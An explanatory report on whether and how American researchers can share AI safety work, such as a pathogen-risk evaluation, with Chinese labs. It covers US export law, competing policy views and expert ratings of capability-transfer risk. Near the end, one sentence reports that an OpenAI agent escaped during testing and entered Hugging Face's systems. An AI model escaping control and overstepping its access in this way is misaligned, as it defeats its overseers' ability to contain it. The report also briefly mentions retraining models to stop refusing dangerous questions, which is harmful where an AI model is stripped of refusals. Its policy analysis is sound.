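# Sharing AI safety research with Chinese researchers: export controls, open science and workable boundaries

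## What sharing safety research involves and when it becomes an export

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems themselves go wrong. American and Chinese researchers both do it, sometimes together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, and has remained first since. The US government restricts the transfer of AI technology to China, and China has its own export rules. Anyone who wants to share a safety finding between the two countries therefore has to work out exactly what they would be transferring and which rules apply.

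Suppose an American group has a new method for testing whether an AI model can help someone design a pathogen, and a laboratory in Shanghai asks for it. What is the group allowed to send?

The case is hypothetical but realistic, because Chinese evaluators already rely heavily on foreign tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, including American ones. Its biological section uses public question sets from abroad, such as LAB-Bench (over 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology) and WMDP-Biology (1,273 questions, whose makers filtered out the most sensitive material before release). The laboratory ran both on Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The public tests also have gaps that would make a new method worth asking for. Every model beat the human experts' 60.5% on WMDP-Biology,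 so the test may have become too easy to be informative, and the laboratory left out autonomous biological research because no standard test for it existed.

### What the group could send

The simplest thing to send is a published paper, which describes how the test works and what the results were. Researchers in Shanghai then get it on the same terms as everyone else, and US export law doesn't restrict published research that meets certain conditions.

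The test questions are more sensitive, because hard questions with answers can also serve as training material. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of cyberattack skills, which a developer could use to train a model in those skills. Even without the answers, a laboratory that wanted to build a dangerous model could use the test scores to measure its progress. Some questions may also contain hazardous biological information that people could use to do harm without AI.

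Evaluators therefore restrict access to their questions. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far language models help beginners with biology, had to agree not to share the questions outside the study. SecureBio, an American group that tests models for biological risk before their release, keeps some tests private, shares others with collaborators and makes others available to anyone. When it runs a private test for an AI company, it withholds the answers and scoring information, forbids the company to train on any part of the test, and reports only summary figures so that the company cannot target particular tasks. It also keeps a reserve of tasks that no outsider sees. The group in the example could avoid sending any questions by running the test on the Shanghai laboratory's model itself and returning a score.

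The code that feeds questions to a model and records its replies is generic, and Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing general frameworks such as Inspect probably exposes nothing sensitive. The code specific to the new method is riskier to share because it may include elicitation techniques, which draw the best possible performance out of a model during a test. A well-known example is telling the model to "think step by step". This helps testers find a model's upper limit, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models, where it improves the product.

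The method may also depend on a special model, such as one the group has retrained to stop refusing dangerous questions. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Once the group has sent the weights, it cannot get them back. The group shares less if it keeps the weights on its own machines and lets the Shanghai researchers send queries, which it can log, limit or cut off. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recommends tiered access to biological AI models, with the most powerful open only to researchers judged responsible.

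Sharing computing time gives a laboratory the use of someone's chips but no information about the pathogen test. The laboratory could use that time to run the test or to train a stronger model.

The remaining forms of sharing are private briefings and joint work. In a private briefing, the group can explain what the paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed and why. Joint work usually conveys the most, because working together also passes on tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. It exposes the most as well. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint testing may require privileged access to the testing systems and the models under test, and a partner with bad intentions could compromise either.

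### The kinds of safety research

A pathogen test is an evaluation, and evaluations are only one branch of the field. The main branches are these:

- Evaluations measure what a model can do, or what it tends to do. They range from question sets to "uplift" studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help.
- Training methods shape a model's behaviour. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes it towards the outputs that get better ratings.
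- Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, partly in order to gather evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use.
- Safeguards are the filters, monitors and controls that developers put around a model to block or catch harmful use.
- Verification is the checking of claims about an AI system or its hardware. An evaluator might try to discover what data a model learned from, while a verifier takes a stated dataset and confirms or refutes that the model trained on it. A technical way of doing such a check, for instance on how much computing power a training run used, is a verification mechanism.
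- Incident reporting is the collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. RAND notes that all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of it.

Safety research is loosely defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, uses "technical safeguards" for a much wider group of methods, including safer training, monitoring during use and tracking models after release. It also warns that none of these reliably prevents harmful behaviour in every context, which is one reason researchers keep looking for better ones at home and abroad.

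### Who gains what

The usual objection to sharing safety research with researchers in China is capability transfer, which means giving someone knowledge, software or access that lets them build or use a more powerful AI system than they otherwise could. This can happen unintentionally, because some safety work improves a model's general performance as a side effect. Bucknall and colleagues call such gains capability externalities.

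They also distinguish two worries that are easy to confuse. Safety research may advance the global frontier, making everyone's systems more capable, including in dangerous ways, or it may improve a rival's position relative to one's own. If the American group's method contained an elicitation technique unknown to anybody else, publishing it would raise the performance of models everywhere, which would trouble a government that fears powerful AI whoever owns it. If the leading American companies were already using the technique in secret, publishing it would leave the frontier where it was but bring Shanghai closer to it, which would trouble a government concerned with its lead.

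Research that is equally available to everyone can still benefit some developers more than others. RAND observes that a few discoveries in interpretability have inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs help most where advanced chips are scarce, as they are for Chinese developers under US export controls.

How much crosses the border also depends on how the two sides work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently, in parallel. "Collaboration" is the joint pursuit of a shared goal, and "cooperation" covers both. They note that scholars do not agree on these terms. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared common intentions for AI without setting up a joint effort. For collaboration,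 they cite the joint testing of a model by the American and British AI safety institutes. In the pathogen case, the two laboratories could coordinate by agreeing to test their own countries' models for this danger and deciding together what score should cause alarm. Neither would need to see the other's questions. If they wrote the questions together, they would be collaborating.

### When sending becomes exporting

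None of these distinctions comes from the law. US law has categories of its own, and four of them matter here.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts any actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, "in any manner", as an export, so an email to Shanghai can be one. Conversations can matter too, because under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) a person releases technology by discussing it with a foreigner, in the United States or abroad, or by letting the foreigner inspect something that reveals it. Exporting is not in itself an offence, and many exports need no licence. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for the university's researchers,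 lists what determines whether one is needed: how the rules classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry on the Commerce Control List are classed as EAR99. Most of these can be exported without a licence, though not to every recipient or for every use.

The classifications change, sometimes quickly. In January 2025 BIS created a control category for certain AI model weights, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same measure tightened the rules on computing time. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered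 in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a set of biology questions requires. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop anyone from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries.

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If the Shanghai laboratory sends a researcher to Boston and the American group shows the visitor controlled technology or source code there, the law treats this as an export to the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that machines run. It also applies to any "foreign person" on the group's own staff. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* defines the term as anyone who is not a US citizen, a green-card holder or a person with protected status,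 such as a refugee. It adds that foreign nationality alone never creates a deemed export, and that most university research involves none because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded from the rules.

BIS uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular foreign companies, universities, institutes and individuals. It lists those it reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporting specified items to them requires a licence, and for many listed bodies the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. The most common licensing policy is a presumption of refusal. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, BIS says that American companies may still deal with listed bodies, but that every such transaction is a "red flag" that calls for caution.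 It also says that the restrictions on a listed university apply to its employees but not its students, which matters for research visits. The restrictions do not automatically apply to legally separate affiliates either. BIS has written a rule to change that, but suspended it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list is a sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and its consequences are much harsher. According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, the assets of those named "are blocked", and Americans may generally not deal with them at all. An organisation can be on both lists, in which case permission from the Treasury does not replace the authorisation BIS requires.

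One file can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the pathogen questions and answers are unpublished and subject to the EAR, but their biology matches no entry on the Commerce Control List. If the Shanghai laboratory is on neither list and has no prohibited use in mind, the group can probably email the file without a licence. If the laboratory is on the Entity List under an entry that covers everything subject to the EAR, the group needs a licence to send the same email, and BIS would probably refuse it. If a Chinese doctoral student from a listed university reads the file in Boston, the university's listing does not cover the student, but the group still has to check the deemed-export rule, with China as the destination. If the laboratory is on the SDN list, the group must first establish whether it may deal with the laboratory at all, so the file's classification hardly matters.

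None of the four tests measures capability transfer directly. A published paper that describes a powerful elicitation technique can improve models in Shanghai without needing a licence, while shipping an ordinary laboratory thermometer to a listed institute may require one.

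## Three views on how much to share

Even when export law allows the American group to email its pathogen test to Shanghai, the group still has to decide whether it should. There are roughly three views. Some people want research to stay open unless there is a specific reason to close it. Others want to cut American researchers off from large parts of the Chinese research system. Several specialists on AI and China would share some safety knowledge and withhold the rest.

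This argument grew out of a fight in Washington over federally funded university research, where the usual examples are explosives, alloys and radar, so much of it is not about AI safety. Only some of the reasons people gave in that fight apply to a pathogen test.

### Open exchange

American universities have made the fullest case for openness. In 2025 Barbara Snyder, president of the Association of American Universities (AAU), and Waded Cruzado, head of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, asked Congress to drop the SAFE Research Act, a bill that would have denied federal research money to people with certain Chinese ties. They accept that the government must forbid some collaborations, but they object to a blanket rule. The Pentagon already publishes a list of foreign institutions engaged in problematic activity, and its programme managers assess proposals one at a time,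 so they can attach conditions to risky projects without stopping harmless ones. Snyder and Cruzado argued that the bill defined "affiliation" so broadly that it would cover language programmes, conferences and work with former students who had gone home to China.

They also see joint work as a source of information. China is already ahead in some critical technologies, and Americans who work with Chinese colleagues find that out early. Ending the partnerships, they wrote, "foists a blindfold on the United States". The Pentagon supported their position in its August 2025 guidance, writing that the benefits of taking part in open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit achieved by placing controls on fundamental research".

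Two publishers' associations made a similar case in a letter on the same bill. STM and AAP (2025) said they shared the aim of protecting American research but expected the bill to weaken the country's security and prosperity by restricting collaboration.

Another part of the argument is that good scientists go where they can publish, travel and choose their collaborators. Snyder and Cruzado warn against severing all ties with "talented researchers" abroad, and the AAU has separately told Congress that badly balanced security rules could make the United States lose its competitive advantage as other countries build up their own research.

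Chinese institutions mostly agree with the American universities. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) attacked a newer American bill that would stop federally funded researchers from writing papers, sharing data or supervising students with blacklisted Chinese organizations. In August, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reported academics' fears that a proposed US rule would bring the two scientific communities close to a "near-complete decoupling". Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has described the growth of technical safety teams in China as part of a wider growth in global cooperation, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

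Unlike the points above, one argument for openness is specific to safety. A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and for some dangers all the leading developers must use it, wherever they are. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, distinguishes these dangers from local ones. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen does its damage there, and China can deal with it, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone. If the American group found a reliable way to stop models from helping with pathogens and kept it secret, someone who wanted such help could turn to a capable model from a developer that lacked the method.

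Supporters of openness add that secrecy around basic research does not last. The claim is easier to defend for AI than for many fields, because China has so many able AI researchers. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner think that US chip controls have slowed China's progress but only postponed the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI. If they are right, withholding a safety finding does not prevent dangerous Chinese models, but it may mean that they arrive before the safeguards do. It is hard to see what a government gains by delaying a rival's safeguards, unless withholding the same finding also delays the rival's capabilities.

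The case for openness is strongest for published papers, since anyone can read them and science depends on them, but much less persuasive for the other things the American group could send. The group cannot use the universities' defence of fundamental research to decide whether to hand over unpublished questions or a model it has retrained to stop refusing. The argument from universal adoption also rests on the assumption that Chinese developers would use what they received.

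### Restriction

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is the leading advocate of restriction in Congress. In May 2026 he and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, the bill that Science and Technology Daily attacked. Moolenaar wants universities to make sure they are not working with Chinese researchers on technologies that China could one day use against the United States. In the committee's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), Banks says that the Chinese Communist Party "should not get a single dime" of American research funding, directly or indirectly.

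Their case starts from the claim that Chinese institutions cannot refuse to serve the military. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Select Committee and of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce, sets out this claim at length. The staff say that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to turn civilian research to military use, applies to every Chinese institution with a research function. They acknowledge that military involvement varies a great deal, and sort universities into four groups. The armed forces run the universities in the top group. The next group consists of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which spend about half their research budgets on projects with clear military applications. The third contains about 60 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, that a state defence-technology agency helps to supervise.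 The fourth consists of civilian universities with defence laboratories or security credentials.

These categories matter for AI safety because the same universities do much of the safety work. The founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of the subject, include Tsinghua, Peking University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An American who refused to deal with any institution with defence ties could talk to few leading Chinese safety researchers. The SIRA Act would be less restrictive. It covers organisations and people on US government blacklists, and it allows waivers for critical national security, scientific or public health interests.

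Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP have shown that contact with defence-linked institutions is common. They found 8,829 papers from the decade to 2024 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions, of which 695 concerned AI and autonomy. The committee's *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, counted about 1,400 more recent papers of this kind, just over half of which involved China's defence research and industrial base. But these counts do not show what the Chinese side learned, or whether it could have learned the same thing from the published results.

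The committee argues that a collaborator learns more than the public does. According to *CCP on the Quad*, research produces practical know-how that never reaches the paper, and people often need this know-how to turn a finding into a working technology. This tacit-knowledge argument is a serious reply to the universities, which say that fundamental research will be public anyway. In the pathogen case, a reader in Shanghai would get only what the American group chose to write down, while a visitor who spent six months with the group would also learn how to write questions that separate real skill from memorised facts, and which ways of prompting a model bring out its full ability.

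That example involves no theft. Jeffrey Stoff, who founded the Center for Research Security & Integrity and supports tighter controls, told the Senate that China's conduct in basic research often involves no espionage or theft of intellectual property as US criminal law defines them, and that official talk of stolen secrets is misleading (Stoff 2025). The House Select Committee on China nonetheless used the word "theft" in the title of *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), which announced Moolenaar's latest rebuttal of the universities. Stoff's point still supports Moolenaar's case for new legislation, because prosecutors can do little about legal transfers.

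The committee adds that the exchange is lopsided. Chinese visitors to the United States can use libraries, laboratories and an open internet, while China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic publications. In a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, 26% said archives had denied them access, and nearly one in ten said the authorities had questioned them.

### Whether "safety" marks out harmless work

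Supporters of openness might answer that safety research is different because it exists to prevent harm. One difficulty is that the same institutions do both safety and capability work. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, published *Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* about the laboratory in the example, and describes such state-backed laboratories as frontrunners in building advanced models. One team there can presumably use what another learns.

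The other difficulty is that "safety" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville of the China Media Project, examines standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar to any Western developer, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

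Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, with only one question reported in detail for all three models, but it illustrates the problem. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standards.

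A method that makes a model follow its developer's rules more reliably will also make it censor more reliably. RAND makes the same point about RLHF, since the human raters can prefer freedom and equality or Party ideology. Human rights groups also object to the choice of partners. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) publicised a study finding that two Chinese AI laboratories with links to state surveillance had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020.

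This is a good argument against sharing research just because it is labeled "safety", but it applies to some safety research more than others. A censor has little use for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and much more use for a better way of training models to obey. Colville does not want to end contact either, and thinks scientists on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

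Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic do object to that dialogue. Both are fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing and held an event in July 2026 on *Countering the CCP's Exploitation of U.S. Academic Research*. They predict that Beijing would offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for looser restrictions on American technology and data. It would then sign agreements that slowed American companies, break those agreements, and demand further concessions for keeping its word in future.

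Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024), which sets out this view, cites the American nuclear company Westinghouse as a precedent. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear programme around a Westinghouse reactor. Over the next decade, as the company worked with China, entities tied to the Chinese government stole its designs and other data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The case shows the risk of taking valuable technology into a partnership with China, but it is weaker evidence about safety exchanges, because a reactor design is the product itself, whereas a safety finding may or may not help anyone build an AI system.

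### Selective sharing

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that neither country will slow down for the other. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Two months later, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposed a modest aim for the dialogue, called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because it considered this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. Contact between them would help each side get better at safety and let each see what precautions the other was taking.

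Sheehan proposes that the two countries share warnings of new threats and good ways to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. Officials would handle sensitive matters, and unofficial experts would handle the rest in talks known as Track II dialogues. Sheehan considers methods for testing whether a model can find new pathogens or evade human control among the most valuable things to share, and the Shanghai laboratory is asking for something very similar.

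Sheehan admits that learning how to test for an ability can be hard to separate from learning how to build it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan writes that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably one "that we would want even our adversaries to adopt". If a technical exchange looked too risky, the two sides could instead discuss their approaches to testing in more general terms.

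Sheehan's figures are invented, but they can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the expected damage from accidents is the chance of an accident multiplied by its size. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents, and "2 percent more capable" means that each is 2 percent larger, expected damage falls to 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765 of its former level. Accidents would have to become a third larger before the technique did more harm than good. By this calculation, the technique in Sheehan's example is clearly beneficial, and many techniques with less favourable figures would be too.

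However, this calculation covers only accidents. Moolenaar is worried about what China might do on purpose, and from that point of view the 2 percent is a harm with no benefit to offset it. Sheehan also does not explain how anyone would measure the benefit or the harm. An average could mislead, because a technique that improved a model by 2 percent overall might improve it far more at one dangerous task.

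Sheehan's case for contact does not require either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, which helps predict what it will do. Without such contact, leaders in both countries will tend to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

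Sheehan also opposes using the dialogue to trade looser US chip export controls for Chinese promises to do more on safety. Making advanced AI safe is a hard and changing problem, and Sheehan argues that a country that worked on it only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only that bargain, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away. This position rules out the deal that de la Bruyère and Picarsic fear, but it leaves their other worry, that Beijing would use the talks to shape global rules in its favour.

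RAND takes a more cautious view. Its researchers start from a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for controlling nuclear weapons. They conclude that Americans should get to know Chinese safety experts now, because later cooperation may depend on it. But they think it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether. They suggest that the two sides discuss how companies manage risk, which "red lines" in a model's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm, and how to set up and run a safety institute. The United States might gain more than China from some of these discussions, since China already has experience of requiring companies to report AI incidents.

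The RAND researchers also answer the claim that secrecy is pointless because China will make the same discoveries. They accept that it probably will eventually, but argue that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress at the top laboratories speeds up. They raise another objection, which applies even to techniques that don't make AI more capable. If China's military trusted its AI systems more because they were somewhat safer, it might use them where a failure could start a crisis. The researchers acknowledge that non-technical advice could have the same effect.

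The two proposals would have the American group share different things. Under Sheehan's, it could explain to the Shanghai laboratory how it tests for pathogen skills, provided that the explanation helped safety much more than capability. Under RAND's, it would discuss what score should cause alarm but keep the method to itself. Timing may explain part of the difference. In January 2025, RAND considered the American lead in technical safety quite clear. Eighteen months later, Sheehan called that lead "far from guaranteed" and expected that some breakthroughs in testing might come from China. If each side has more to learn from the other, both lose more by following RAND's cautious approach.

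Others in this camp would go further. Castro proposes shared tracking of AI incidents, and joint exercises in which researchers from both countries probe advanced models for ways to misuse them. These would need strict protection for intellectual property. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government, because a leadership that felt threatened might cut corners on safety. They reject the idea of competing on capabilities while sharing all safety work, because capabilities and safety are too closely linked. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, expected little from the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi but still wanted them to start building channels they would need later.

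Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, also makes a harder-headed American case for contact. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Chu argues talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what its failures are. Without them, Chu said, the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

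### What Chinese authors make of the offer

A remark like Chu's is unlikely to reassure anyone in Beijing, where some writers already suspect that American talk of safety hides another purpose. Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, expresses this suspicion carefully in *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI Threat' Theory") (谢, 2026). Discussing Western alarm about Chinese humanoid robots, Xie asks whether people judge the risk of a technology by how a country uses it or by which country has it. Xie writes that commentators call it innovation when the US Army studies such robots and a threat when Chinese institutions do the same. The talk of threats then justifies restrictions on Chinese technology, and the restrictions make such talk seem more necessary.

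Xie calls military AI a real danger and wants the main AI powers, including China, to talk about it more, based on specific risks and standards that apply to everyone. But Xie complains that each new technology restriction leaves less room for that conversation.

The state-run tabloid Global Times is blunter. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of two rival companies expressed support. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed their calls to a wish to keep their dominance of the market. Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. The newspaper also argues for cooperation. Chen's *US AI race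 mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reported experts' view that no winner of the race could escape the risks of AI. The Global Times chooses its experts, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think.

The suspicion has some basis. Sheehan wants safety talks and chip controls at the same time, and de la Bruyère and Picarsic want democracies to set the world's AI rules. But sharing a safety method is different from asking a company to slow down. A Chinese company that slowed down would be giving something up based on an American argument, while a laboratory in Shanghai that received a new pathogen test could run it and decide for itself whether it was any good.

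Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is the clearest Chinese advocate of practical exchange. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) proposes starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where the two governments' interests are closest. For failures of the models themselves, Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare methods of evaluation, pre-release testing and incident reporting. That is more technical contact than RAND would allow and roughly what Sheehan favors.

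Xiao criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing has asked for substantive talks without publicly saying what it wants from them. Xiao would like both to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This is a smaller request than the trade Sheehan rules out, because it concerns only the timing of controls. Chinese and American researchers also have fewer chances to meet than they used to, and some may fear that attending a technical discussion will make later travel harder. Xiao therefore proposes holding these discussions online or in third countries.

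### Where the views part

People who hold these positions disagree about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of those disagreements. The most basic is over how much a safety finding would also help its recipients build more capable AI. Sheehan's rule is useful only if people can estimate this before they share something, and RAND avoids technical subjects largely because it doubts that they can. The amount surely differs between a pathogen test and a new training method, and Bucknall and colleagues have compared several kinds of safety work on this point.

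People also disagree about whether past exchanges leaked sensitive knowledge, partly because they have different exchanges in mind. Castro points to American and Soviet scientists who worked together on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. De la Bruyère and Picarsic point to Westinghouse, and Moolenaar to thousands of university papers. A fair comparison would need to establish what the other side gained that it could not have got by other means, and whether anyone tried to keep the dangerous parts out.

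Another question is whether the law can separate research that should be shared from research that should not. The universities think existing project-by-project reviews already do this. *CCP on the Quad* describes a gap in which an American may need a licence to send certain technology to a blacklisted Chinese university, yet may do fundamental research with that university on something more advanced. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) reports that the old premise that openness is an American strength is under pressure. Moolenaar and Banks would rely on lists of institutions, which are easy to apply but do not distinguish a pathogen test from a missile design. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would match security measures to the risk of each piece of research and define more clearly which information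 needs protection. This would suit selective sharing better, but someone would have to assess every finding.

Exchange makes people safer only if developers adopt what they learn and adoption does not tempt them into riskier uses. Shanghai AI Lab's use of foreign biology tests and British testing software shows that Chinese evaluators adopt published methods, but not that any Chinese company has changed or delayed a model as a result. Xiao gives an example of help going the other way. When an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. That help came from a capable model that anyone could download, not from a safety finding.

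## How much capability different safety findings carry

No one seems to have measured how much a particular safety finding would help its recipient build more capable AI. Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, have made the most systematic attempt to judge this. They examined what could go wrong if rival countries worked together on each of four kinds of safety research.

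### Four risks in four kinds of research

Two of the risks concern capability, since joint work may advance the global frontier or bring a rival closer to it. The work may also expose secrets about strategic technology outside AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI could do to it. Finally, a partner may use the cooperation to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in software that both sides will run, or by misusing computing time lent for safety experiments.

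The table gives their ratings. "Protocols" are written procedures and standards, and "infrastructure" means the computers and software on which safety research runs.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
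| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification carries little capability because a verifier checks claims about a system rather than trying to improve it. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used will not make the next run better. The parties can also limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance on what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members agreed to let each other's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

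But verification has other dangers. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how the owner protects the site, and building a check into a chip may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. A partner who helps write the checking software could leave a way to fake compliance in the code. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

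Protocols get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record what all parties already know. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without teaching each other how to build AI systems. The main worry is political, since states and companies try to get their own preferences into international standards. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese actors who pushed standards through the UN's telecommunications agency and then used trade rules to enforce them on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse the exception.

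Infrastructure and evaluations are riskier to share. Software that speeds up safety experiments can speed up other experiments too, although so much AI software already exists that a little more may not matter. Shared computers are riskier than software because a partner could tamper with them or use them for other purposes, but secret progress is also harder on a machine that the other side can watch. Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but they may include elicitation techniques. Tests for biological or cyber dangers also draw on specialist knowledge about weapons, which tests for biased or false content don't need.

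All these ratings are expert judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues reached by reasoning from examples, without experiments. They do not define how much harm counts as "minimal" or "moderate", and they did not study the benefits of each area. They also say that a higher rating is no reason to avoid an area. The order seems plausible, but each label covers very different work. A check built into an advanced chip could easily reveal more than a test for social bias, even though verification is rated as lower risk.

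*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a slightly more generous view. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab. It describes some research as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors risk very little by working on it together. This category includes certain risk evaluations and agreed risk thresholds, as well as verification and risk-management standards. The document suggests that researchers at rival companies would consider at least some evaluations safe to collaborate on, but it is not independent confirmation, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues on this point and Bucknall was a contributor.

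### Topics for unofficial talks

A year before the Bucknall study, Guest and Williams's *Topics for track IIs* (2024) addressed the narrower question of what American and Chinese experts could discuss in Track II dialogues without leaking anything sensitive.

They considered two dangers. One is proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use capability. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how capable a country's systems already are. This is easy to do by accident. A developer who mentions having started to test for a certain danger may lead others to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its newest model is capable enough to pose that danger. Bucknall and colleagues largely leave out this second danger, since their category of other secrets concerns technology outside AI.

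It is less clear whether such disclosures make an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of technology races. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in one model, but in the other it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Guest and Williams think national security is a sounder reason for caution than any effect on the race.

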